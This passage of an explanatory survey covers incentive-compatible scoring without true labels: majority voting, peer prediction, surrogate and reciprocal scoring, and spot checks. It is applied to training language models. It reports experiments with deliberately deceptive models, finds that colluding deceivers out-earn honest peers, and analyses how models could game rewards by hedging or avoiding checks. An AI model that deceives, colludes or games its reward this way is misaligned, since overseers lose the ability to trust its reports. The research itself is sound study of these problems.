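A developer could withhold the reward when the model seems unsure. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reinforces an answer only if it wins the vote by a clear margin, since on hard questions correct answers may be rare and the most common answer may be wrong. This avoids pushing the model toward one side of a near tie, but a wrong answer with a clear majority still earns the reward.

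### How wrong votes can help

He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which almost all of the model's majority votes were wrong and trained it on those votes. Its performance still improved on two sets of competition problems. This suggests that training on votes does more than strengthen the model's existing preference on each question, because strengthening wrong answers should not help.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and updates the model's parameters once. In their measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the resulting change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong vote barely affects its own question. Wrong votes do harm only if many of their gradients point in the same direction. If the directions are unrelated, these gradients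 largely cancel out, while those from right votes reinforce one another.

Wilson and colleagues found that, on five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error. They then corrupted the correct labels and measured the cosine between the new update and the original, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they randomly flipped up to 30 percent of the labels. When they chose which labels to flip by response length, it fell to 0.29 with 20 percent flipped and −0.13 with 31 percent flipped, which means the update pointed slightly against the original.

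Random label errors have the same effect as random errors in the faulty rain gauge. If each label has an independent chance ε of being wrong, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. The same factor is the slope for a gauge that makes both kinds of error at rate ε. However, a rain gauge doesn't change when the forecaster does. In majority voting, the model supplies both the answers and the labels, so training can change the errors in the labels.

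The model also improved on problems outside the training set. Of 66 difficult test problems on which its majority answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, about three times the rate that resampling alone would produce. Training with correct labels still worked better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on 500 test problems from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for training with votes.

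Training on votes also made the model more overconfident. At the start, the share of its answers that agreed with the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points when the model trained on votes but stayed at 9 to 10 points when it trained on correct labels.

These runs were far shorter than the 1,000 steps after which He and colleagues saw their most stable settings collapse. Over nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined closely, errors from voting built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The effect is small, but shared errors of this kind grow in Ding's model. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many questions involve the same misconception, or when a model returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate.

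A separate model can supply information that the model being trained lacks. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a model for writing responses that a second model, the scoring model, assigns high probability. They trained a small Qwen model this way and had two AI judges compare its responses with those of the original. With the most capable scoring model, the trained version won 70 percent of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. When the scoring model had random parameters, the trained version won 55.8 percent, so much of the gain depended on what the scoring model had learned. The reward still measures how probable a response is under the scoring model, not whether it is correct.

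## Can other forecasters' reports stand in for the outcome?

If several people forecast tomorrow's rain, a scorer can grade each report against the others. The other reports are a reference signal because they tend to vary with the weather and the forecaster being graded doesn't write them. Whether this method penalizes hedging depends on how the scorer compares the reports.

### Why agreement is not enough

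The simplest way to score two forecasters against each other is to penalize each by the squared difference between their reports. Two honest forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.7 each lose 0.2² = 0.04. If they both report 0.5 instead, they lose nothing.

Forecasters don't need to collude for this score to pull them toward 0.5. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each forecaster has a private instrument that reads "wet" or "dry". Each instrument is right 80 percent of the time, and the two make their errors independently. A forecaster whose instrument reads "wet" then believes 0.8, and one whose instrument reads "dry" believes 0.2. If one instrument reads "wet", the other does too with probability

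0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A forecaster who believes 0.8 therefore expects an honest peer to report 0.8 with probability 0.68 and 0.2 with probability 0.32. The average, 0.608, has the lowest expected squared difference from the peer's report. But a peer who reasons the same way will report 0.608 or 0.392, which lowers the best report to 0.539. Each further round brings it closer to 0.5, and the process ends only when both forecasters report 0.5 regardless of their instrument readings.

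*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a general result by Waggoner and Chen that scores rewarding two people for giving similar answers elicit common knowledge, meaning what both of them know and know that they both know. In the example, the only common knowledge is that it rains half the time.

### Predicting a peer's report

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, avoids this problem. The scorer uses each report to predict a peer's report, then grades the prediction with a proper scoring rule, using the peer's actual report in place of the faulty rain gauge's reading.

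Suppose the scorer counts a peer's report as "wet" if it is above 0.5 and "dry" if it is below, and tosses a coin if it is exactly 0.5. An honest peer is then a gauge that is wrong 20 percent of the time. A forecaster with belief p gives "wet" a probability of

q(p) = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

As with the gauge, the scorer applies the Brier score to q(r), but uses the peer's answer as the outcome. A report of 0.8 becomes a prediction of 0.68, and a report of 0.5 stays at 0.5. If a forecaster who believes 0.8 hedges by reporting 0.5, and no one else hedges, they expect an extra penalty of (0.68 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.032, about a third of the penalty with real outcomes.

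Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) state in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that any proper scoring rule works for this purpose. They describe the guarantee as a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning each participant does strictly best by being honest as long as the others are honest too.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* points out that the original mechanism requires full knowledge of the common prior, the probabilities that link the participants' information. In the example, the guarantee holds only if the scorer knows how often it rains and how accurate the instruments are, and the forecasters agree with those figures. A forecaster who merely distrusts the peer's instrument can have a reason to hedge again. If the forecaster who believes 0.8 thinks that instrument is right only 60 percent of the time, they give a probability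 of 0.56 that the peer will report "wet." The scorer's formula produces that prediction from a report of 0.6, so the forecaster's best report is 0.6 rather than 0.8.

### Equilibria other than honesty

Honest reporting is best for a forecaster only if the peers are honest, and other ways of reporting can also be best if the peers use them. The table gives four equilibria for the example. In each, no forecaster can reduce their expected loss by changing only their own reports.

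| What every forecaster does | Expected loss per forecaster | What the reports reveal about the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly (0.8 or 0.2) | 0.218 | Everything the forecasters know |
| Inverts every belief (0.2 for 0.8) | 0.218 | The same, to anyone who knows to invert them back |
| Always reports 0.5 | 0.25 | Nothing |
| Always reports 1 | 0.04 | Nothing |

If everyone hedges at 0.5, they all score worse than honest forecasters would. But a forecaster who reports 0.8 instead scores even worse, because the peers' reports have become coin tosses. The group scores best when everyone claims certainty of rain every day. Kong and colleagues note that in peer prediction, honesty usually does not have the highest expected payoff, and some competing strategies convey no information.

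Kong and Schoenebeck's *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proposes a way to make most of these alternatives unprofitable. It builds on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a 2004 method by Drazen Prelec that asks participants for their own answer and a forecast of everyone else's answers. With these forecasts, the scorer doesn't need to know the common prior.

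The Disagreement Mechanism pays each participant for agreeing with others but pays the group as a whole for disagreement. Participants who have coordinated in advance know what the others will say, so each earns more by using that knowledge to agree, which reduces the group's total. Honesty then pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for those that only relabel the answers. Inverting every belief is one of these and pays the same as honesty. The label-swapping argument shows that honesty can do no better than this tie.

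### What players do in practice

Evidence on how people respond to these mechanisms is limited. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Participants played a game with several others in real time, over many rounds. The researchers then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring something unseen from a sequence of observations, to infer the players' strategies from their actions.

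*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) reports that players in experiments have coordinated on untruthful equilibria more often than on the truthful one. Repeated play lets people discover which shared answer is rewarded. A language model in reinforcement learning goes through far more rounds than any human player, so it could easily reach an untruthful equilibrium too.

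### Correcting a noisy reference

Surrogate scoring aims for a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is best even if the peers are not honest. Its starting point is a yes-or-no reference z with known error rates. Let e₁ be the chance that the reference says "dry" when it rains, and e₀ the chance that it says "wet" when it stays dry. The scorer looks for a corrected loss C(r, z) whose average equals the true loss L(r, y) in both kinds of weather:

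(1 − e₁)C(r, 1) + e₁C(r, 0) = L(r, 1)

e₀C(r, 1) + (1 − e₀)C(r, 0) = L(r, 0)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

C(r, 1) = [(1 − e₀)L(r, 1) − e₁L(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

C(r, 0) = [(1 − e₁)L(r, 0) − e₀L(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose both error rates are 0.3, so the denominator is 0.4. For a report of 0.8, the true Brier losses are 0.04 and 0.64. If the reference says "wet", the corrected loss is

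(0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64) / 0.4 = −0.41

A negative loss is a reward. If the reference is "dry", the corrected loss is 1.09. When it rains, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.41) + 0.3 × 1.09 = 0.04, which equals the loss computed from the true outcome. The table gives the results for three reports.

| Report | Corrected loss if the reference says "wet" | Corrected loss if it says "dry" | Expected loss at belief 0.8 |
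|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.41 | 1.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0.20 |

The last column is identical to the one for real outcomes, so the penalty for hedging is again 0.09. This assumes that the reference's errors are independent of the forecaster's information, given the actual weather.

The correction makes the score much noisier, with variance proportional to 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)². For the honest forecaster in the example, the variance is about nine times what it would be with real outcomes. Their average advantage over a hedger would reach twice its standard error after roughly 260 questions, instead of 28.

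With error rates of 0.45, the corrected loss for a report of 0.8 is either −2.66 or 3.34. When the two error rates add up to 1, the point at which the rain gauge became useless, the formula divides by zero.

### Finding the error rates without outcomes

In practice, the scorer has no reference with known error rates. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu and colleagues construct one from the forecasts. They pick a peer at random and draw a yes-or-no answer from the peer's report, so that a report of 0.8 becomes "wet" with probability 0.8. They then estimate the error rates from how often peers agree.

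Let p be the share of days on which it rains. If the peers' errors are independent, the chances that one, two and three of these answers all say "wet" are

p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀

p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀²

p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³

The scorer can measure all three chances over many questions and solve for p, e₁ and e₀. If it rains on 30 percent of days and both error rates are 0.3, the chances are 0.42, 0.21 and about 0.12.

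But there is always a second solution. The same three numbers would result if it rained on 70 percent of days and the peers were wrong 70 percent of the time. This is the inversion problem again, and comparing four or more answers doesn't settle it. The scorer needs to know from an outside source whether it rains on more or fewer than half of all days. If it rains on exactly half, knowing that doesn't distinguish the two solutions, though Liu and Chen suggest shifting the balance by adding questions with known answers.

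Given that bit, and enough questions and forecasters, honesty is best as long as each peer follows the same strategy on every question and the peers' average report still varies with the weather. A forecaster no longer has to guess whether the others are honest. Peers who shade 0.8 to 0.6 only make the reference noisier, and the correction allows for that. But if all the peers report 0.5 every time, both error rates are 0.5. The mechanism then gives everyone a score of zero, so it doesn't penalize hedging.

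The method also assumes that each forecaster is equally reliable on every question and that at least three forecasters answer each one.

### Tests on real forecasts

Real forecasters are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions exactly, so Liu and colleagues tried the method on 14 datasets. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, and three from a later competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The other seven came from studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with questions on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. The researchers calculated each forecaster's surrogate score without using the outcomes and compared it with the true score.

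The correlation between the surrogate and true scores exceeded 0.8 on nine of the 14 datasets, whether measured with the Brier score, the logarithmic score or a ranking measure. On average, an increase of 1 in the true Brier loss went with an increase of 0.74 in the surrogate loss. Overall, the surrogate scores understated the true losses by around 20 percent. Shared mistakes could produce this pattern, because a peer who is wrong in the same way as the forecaster makes both look accurate.

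The method was less reliable for identifying individual experts. Of the forecasters it placed in the top 10 percent, 40 percent belonged there by Brier score, which was still better than four competing methods. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell but stayed above 0.5 on at least half of the datasets.

These tests examine how to measure accuracy, not whether forecasters have an incentive to be honest. The forecasters weren't paid according to surrogate scores, and the tournaments awarded prizes based on outcomes. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* therefore leaves open whether people would report the same numbers if the surrogate score determined their pay.

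### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues take a simpler approach that depends more on choosing the right forecasters. In reciprocal scoring, the organizer recruits people with strong track records and divides them into two independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns a larger prize for a smaller squared distance between the prediction and that median.

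Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, or how many COVID-19 deaths a mask mandate would have prevented. Nobody can observe the same country both with and without the mandate. Comparing forecasts conditional on a mandate does not solve this, because governments are more likely to impose one when deaths are already high. Reciprocal scoring lets researchers ask forecasters directly about the effect of introducing the mandate immediately.

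The score is a form of plain agreement, so it has the same weakness. Karger and colleagues illustrate the weakness with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, if only one forecaster changes their answer, that forecaster loses the prize.

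Karger and colleagues rule out lazy answers by assuming that at least one forecaster always makes an effort, that the others know this, and that everyone who makes an effort expects to reach the same answer. The careful answer is then the only equilibrium. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the logic in terms of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. The most accurate answer stands out if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, but 0.5 also stands out on a yes-or-no question.

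Private information is a further problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article has no reason to use it if the other team hasn't seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The other team's median is then much like a better-informed judge's estimate, so honesty is close to the best strategy.

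In the first of two studies, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, Brier scoring against real outcomes, or a control group with no incentive for accuracy. The questions had answers the researchers could check. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under Brier scoring, with no statistically significant difference, and both groups were more accurate than the control group.

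In the second study, forecasters with excellent records predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. The teams converged on a ranking of the policies that Karger and colleagues consider sound even in hindsight. Convergence alone is weak evidence, because the score rewards agreement whether or not the ranking is right. The randomized study is more informative and suggests that forecasters who expect diligence from one another don't necessarily fall back on a safe default answer. Gao and colleagues' players, by contrast, could learn over many rounds how to coordinate.

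### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Their models answer in free text, so no simple formula gives the probability of a peer's answer. A separate model, which they call the expert even though it can be very weak, estimates it. The expert predicts one participant's answer B, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer A. The participant who wrote A receives

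ln Pr(B given A) − ln Pr(B)

This is how much A improves the expert's logarithmic score. In the rain example, suppose the participants answer only "wet" or "dry". An expert that understands the instruments gives "wet" a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.68 after reading "wet" from another participant. The reward is 0.31 if the prediction comes true and −0.45 if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.07. A participant who gives the same answer every day teaches the expert nothing and earns zero. If all the participants do this, they also earn zero because the expert can already predict their answers, so claiming certainty of rain every day no longer earns a reward.

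Qiu and colleagues prove that if the participants and the expert share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. With a large and varied pool of participants and experts, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium even when their priors differ.

Relabeled reports still earn the same reward as honest ones, and for probability forecasts, relabeling can be a form of hedging. Suppose every forecaster reports 0.6 when they believe 0.8, and 0.4 when they believe 0.2. An expert that has learned this code gets as much information from these reports as from honest ones, so the rewards are the same. The reward therefore favors informative reports, but not necessarily calibrated ones. Surrogate scoring handles this better because it compares the reported number with an estimate of the outcome.

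### Recovering truthful answers

The participants in the training experiment were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. Before each prediction, it read three earlier questions with both participants' answers so that it could infer how their answers were related. The experiment included 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

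The researchers first made a model less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction reward. This second training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than rewarding answers that a judge model rated highly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training made little difference to a Llama model that had not learned to deceive.

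Smaller experts were often better at detecting deception. Judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so it gains little from reading an honest participant's answer. A weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more.

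Detecting deception is easier than detecting errors in general. Another test measured how well the rewards tracked the correctness of individual answers. The correlation was 0.19 with an expert model of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A judge model of 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong while the reward varies continuously. The correlation between average reward and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

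The theorem covers a single participant who deceives while the rest are honest. It leaves out collusion, which Qiu and colleagues call a challenging open problem. In their tests on groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceptive participant earned less than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, deception earned more than honesty. With a much smaller expert, a deceptive participant would generally have earned more by switching to honesty, even in a mostly deceptive group. The training experiment had three honest participants out of four, so its success doesn't show what would happen if most of the models shared the same fault.

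### When forecasters share mistakes

Participants can agree on a wrong answer without intending to deceive. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who knows this may still say Florida if their pay depends on matching others.

Their second example concerns students who grade each other's essays. Judging quality takes effort, and each grader reaches the right verdict only 70 percent of the time. Checking grammar is easier and gives the right verdict on the writing 90 percent of the time. Two graders who judge quality independently therefore agree on 58 percent of essays, while two who check only grammar agree on 82 percent. Two who look only at length always agree. A mechanism that rewards agreement may therefore give a larger reward for the less useful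 judgment.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking participants for their own answer and, if they wish, the answers that less informed people would give. An expert can say Maine and predict that others will say Florida, but someone who has never heard of the correct answer can't predict that others will give it. The mechanism uses this asymmetry to pay more for knowledge that is harder to acquire.

Copies of one language model are an extreme case of peers who are likely to make the same mistakes, because they learned from the same data. Suppose the peers are copies that always give identical yes-or-no answers, and these answers are wrong 30 percent of the time. Surrogate scoring infers reliability from agreement, so it estimates that both error rates are zero and treats the copies' answer as the truth. A forecaster with independent evidence who believes the probability of "wet" is 0.8 expects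 the copies to say "wet" with probability only 0.62. The forecaster therefore maximizes their expected score by hedging to 0.62 to allow for the copies' errors.

A copy scored against other copies has the opposite incentive. Suppose they all report 0.8 on some days and 0.2 on others. The three equations then recover the copies' shared belief instead of the weather. On a day when they all believe 0.8, the corrected Brier loss for a report r averages (1 − r)². The correction was supposed to restore the incentives of real outcomes, but a copy now does best by reporting 1 even though it believes 0.8.

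Random sampling makes the copies' answers vary but doesn't remove their shared misconceptions, just as in majority voting. Models from different developers are probably better peers, although overlapping training data could give them some of the same mistakes. Qiu and colleagues found that their method could still detect deception in a mixed group of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. But if all the peers believe the same falsehood, adding more peers who believe it only makes it look better supported. Checking even a few answers against the truth can expose the falsehood.

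## How many true labels does it take to make hedging costly?

Developers can often get true labels for only a few questions, perhaps one in a hundred, by looking up the answer or paying an expert to work it out. If they choose those questions at random, honest reporting is still strictly best on every question. But the penalty for hedging shrinks with the share of questions graded, so other parts of the reward can easily outweigh it.

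### Grading at random

Suppose the developer grades each question with probability e and makes the draw after the forecaster reports. A graded question gets its Brier loss and an ungraded one gets zero. For a forecaster with belief p, a report of r has an expected loss of

e[(p − r)² + p(1 − p)] + (1 − e) × 0 = e(p − r)² + ep(1 − p)

The report affects only the term e(p − r)², so honest reporting is strictly best for any e above zero. The same holds for every strictly proper score, because multiplying an expected loss by a positive number doesn't change which report minimizes it. Random grading also meets the general condition for a reference signal, because the signal is now "wet", "dry" or "ungraded", and the chance of "wet" is ep, which still varies with the belief.

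If the developer grades 1 percent of questions, a forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 0.5 adds 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 to their expected loss.

The forecaster may know e, and e may differ from one question to the next. But they must not know the result of the draw, because if they learn in advance that a question will go ungraded, every report on it has the same loss.

### When other rewards outweigh the penalty

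Now suppose the developer adds a consistency penalty with weight w. In the earlier example, random errors cost an honest forecaster 0.005 on the negation check, while a fixed 0.5 costs nothing. If the developer grades only the question about rain, a full retreat to 0.5 beats honesty when

w × 0.005 > e(p − 0.5)²

With a belief of 0.8 and 1 percent of questions graded, the right side is 0.0009, so w must stay below 0.18. (The random errors add slightly to the graded loss, which lowers the limit to 0.175.) For a belief of 0.6, the limit is 0.02. If the developer grades every question, both limits are a hundred times higher.

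A weight below the limit doesn't prevent a partial retreat. Suppose the forecaster moves a fraction h of the way from their belief to 0.5, and the random errors shrink in proportion. The graded loss grows with h², while the consistency penalty falls with (1 − h)². Ignoring the errors' small effect on the graded loss, the best choice is

h = 0.005w / (0.005w + e(p − 0.5)²)

This is above zero for any positive weight. At the weight limit of 0.18 it is one half, so the best report averages 0.65. The combined penalty for that report is 0.00045, half the penalty for either honesty or a full retreat. To keep the best report at 0.79 or higher, the developer would need a weight below about 0.006.

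Other small biases also have more influence when the developer grades fewer questions. When the developer graded every question, the raters in the earlier example who slightly disliked confident forecasts moved the best report only from 0.8 to 0.79. If the developer grades 10 percent of questions, the same raters move it to 0.70. At 3.3 percent or less, they move it to 0.5.

### Making each label count for more

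The developer can restore the penalty by dividing each graded loss by e. Each question is graded with probability e, and its loss when graded is 1/e times as large, so the expected loss is the same as under full grading. The limit on the consistency weight for a full retreat returns to 18.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) applies this adjustment to a related problem, in which a company asks experts to predict the results of several possible actions but will see the result of only the action it takes. Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overwhelmed teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each test. Students will neglect questions that the assistant is unlikely to grade. To prevent this, the assistant must give every question some chance of being graded and weight the graded question's score by the inverse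 of its chance.

The weighting matters most when the chance of grading depends on the report. Suppose a developer grades 2 percent of forecasts of 0.8, because they look bold, but only 1 percent of forecasts of 0.5. Without weights, a forecaster who believes 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032 from reporting honestly and 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 from hedging at 0.5. Hedging has the lower expected loss only because forecasts of 0.5 are graded less often. Dividing each loss by the forecast's chance of being graded restores the expected losses to 0.16 for honesty and 0.25 for hedging.

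Grading fewer questions with larger penalties makes scores noisier. With 1 percent of questions graded, an honest report of 0.8 usually receives no penalty, but occasionally receives 4 if it rains or 64 if it stays dry. A hedged report of 0.5 occasionally receives 25. On a single question, the standard deviation of the difference between the two penalties rises from 0.24 under full grading to about 2.6. Large penalties may also be impractical with human participants. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that harsh punishment can motivate people even when checks are rare, but that most real applications cannot make anyone's total payment negative.

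### How many labels expose a hedger?

When training a model, the number of labels matters as well as the chance that a question is graded, because the model responds to the rewards it actually receives. A person who understands the scoring rule can instead respond to the expected penalty before anyone grades a question.

The number needed follows from the honest forecaster's advantage on one graded question, which is

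0.25 − (p − y)²

On average this equals (p − 0.5)². The outcome changes it by 2p − 1, so its standard deviation is 2|p − 0.5|√(p(1 − p)). Averaging over n independent labels divides the standard deviation by √n. The average advantage equals two standard errors when

n = 16p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

| Belief | Expected penalty per label for reporting 0.5 | Labels needed | Questions needed if 1 percent get labels |
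|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 28 | 2,800 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 84 | 8,400 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 384 | 38,400 |
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | 1,584 | 158,400 |

A few dozen labels are thus enough to expose someone who hides strong beliefs, but detecting hidden weak beliefs takes hundreds or thousands. The logarithmic score gives similar results, requiring about 33 labels for a belief of 0.8.

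Partial hedging is harder to detect. For a hedged report of r, the formula has (p − r)² in place of (p − 0.5)². Telling a report of 0.7 from an honest 0.8 takes 256 labels, and telling 0.79 from 0.8 takes 25,600. The hedges that are hardest to detect also reduce accuracy the least.

These figures assume that the labels are correct and the questions are independent. If each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, Liu and Chen's correction keeps honest reporting strictly optimal, but the number of labels needed at a belief of 0.8 rises from 28 to about 53. Related questions also add less information than independent ones, so ten questions about the same storm may provide little more information than one.

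### Spot checks and effort

So far we have assumed that the forecaster already has a belief and only has to report it. But forming the belief may take work, and then a tiny chance of grading is no longer enough. Suppose some research would move a forecaster's probability of rain from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. This would lower their expected loss on a graded question from 0.25 to 0.16. If they dislike the effort as much as a loss of 0.009, they will do the research only if the chance of grading exceeds 0.009/0.09, or 10 percent.

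Teachers face this problem when students grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant can check some of the grades, and the teacher must decide how to reward the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares two schemes. Both reward a checked grade for agreeing with the assistant's. For unchecked grades, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other gives every student the same reward.

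In their model, a student can read an essay carefully, at some cost in effort, or glance at it for free. A glance reveals something like the essay's length, which says nothing about its quality but looks the same to every student. Under constant pay, careful and honest grading is a student's best choice, whatever the others do, once the chance of a check reaches

cost of effort / extra reward for a careful grade when checked

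Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction does not reduce the number of checks needed, even though it uses more information. Their proof assumes that, if effort were free and nobody checked, students would earn more by all relying on the glance than by all grading carefully. Peer prediction then needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone as constant pay needs to make it each student's best choice. This is because peer prediction rewards careful grading only when the other students also grade carefully. If the others all grade by length, a student who reads carefully loses the rewards for agreeing with them, and the spot checks have to make up for that loss, which does not arise under constant pay.

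Under some further assumptions, the theorem covers every mechanism Gao and colleagues knew of that needs no advance knowledge of how participants' information is related and can work with as few as three participants. It therefore excludes the original peer prediction mechanism of Miller and colleagues and the Bayesian Truth Serum. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) reach the same conclusion when the glance is somewhat informative. They report that a system with spot checks and constant rewards worked well over three years in a large class, though they did not compare it with peer prediction there.

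Xu and colleagues think the result depends too much on its assumptions. One is that the teacher cannot change the size of the rewards. If the teacher can multiply the reward for a checked grade, constant pay can work with as few checks as the teacher likes, just as dividing by e restores the penalty for hedging. Gao and colleagues also assume that rewards add up across essays, but a teacher could instead reward students by rank.

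In simulations with payment by rank, Xu and colleagues found that peer prediction could replace a good deal of checking. They modeled 50 workers labeling 500 items, with error rates taken from a real crowdsourcing dataset. When workers put in 60 percent of full effort, two simple scores based on agreement motivated them better than checking 60 percent of the items. Several complex scores did slightly worse than checking half the items. All the scores did poorly when effort was low, because a worker's peers were mostly guessing.

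But the simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort guessed independently rather than relying on a shared shortcut such as an essay's length. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts are common in practice. People who label chatbot answers, for example, may judge an answer by how authoritative it sounds because checking whether it is true takes longer. Copies of one language model are likely to share shortcuts too, so Gao and colleagues' pessimistic model may fit them better than the simulations do.

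### Mixing a few labels into AI training

AI researchers have also tried adding a few true labels to training that otherwise rewards a model for agreeing with itself or being confident. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six test sets.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabeled problems, best label-free method | 38.3% |
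| 1,000 labeled problems | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, simply combined | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, with TraPO | 42.6% |

Training on 1,000 labeled problems improved accuracy slightly more than training on 45,000 unlabeled ones. Simply adding unlabeled problems to the labeled ones helped little. TraPO instead uses the labeled problems to select among the unlabeled ones. It tracks how the share of correct answers to each labeled problem changes during training, and how the share of answers that match the majority changes for each unlabeled problem. It then trains mainly on the unlabeled problems whose pattern of change resembles that of the labeled ones. TraPO with 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled problems outperformed training on all 45,000 problems with labels.

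These results show that a few labels can prevent the collapse that is common in training on self-generated rewards. They provide little evidence about hedging, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

A developer can also choose which questions to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate whether a model's majority answer is reliable. The method keeps the answers that seem reliable and uses true labels for the others, where they should help most. *DE-Venus* (2026) likewise puts active selection of training questions ahead of its methods for handling missing or noisy labels.

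Choosing questions this way makes sense when labels are expensive, but it changes the incentives. If answers that look reliable are never checked, a model can avoid checks by giving a fixed, coherent set of hedged forecasts, which might look reliable. A developer can limit the problem by giving every question at least a small chance of receiving a true label and weighting the graded losses to account for those chances.

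### Questions that nobody can check

Some questions, such as what the climate will be in 2100, have no chance of getting a label, however the developer chooses which questions to label. If the model can tell these from checkable questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, the impossibility result applies in full to the uncheckable ones. Chen and colleagues prove the equivalent for decisions. If the company will certainly not take some action, two experts who disagree only about that action would expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for both.

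Their example shows how an expert can exploit this. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. Earlier forecasts of the chance of profit were 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. The company pays the expert for improving on the earlier forecasts, but only for the investment it makes. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert falsely reports a zero chance for wind, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects an improvement in the Brier score of (2/3 − 1/3)² = 1/9.

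*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a label that depends on the report. The company could fix this by sometimes choosing investments at random, but it would then occasionally make one it expects to do worse. Most AI developers don't have even this option for questions about the distant future.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions that can receive labels and 1,000 that cannot. A policy that reports honestly on all of them has the same graded loss as one that reports honestly on the first thousand and answers 0.5 to the rest. If the developer adds any consistency penalty, the hedging policy scores better, because its fixed answers contain no random errors.

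The model may still report honestly on both kinds of question. Training changes parameters that affect many answers at once, so a habit of stating its beliefs about tomorrow's weather may carry over to questions about the climate in 2100. The reward doesn't guarantee this generalization, so experiments are needed to measure how well calibration carries over.

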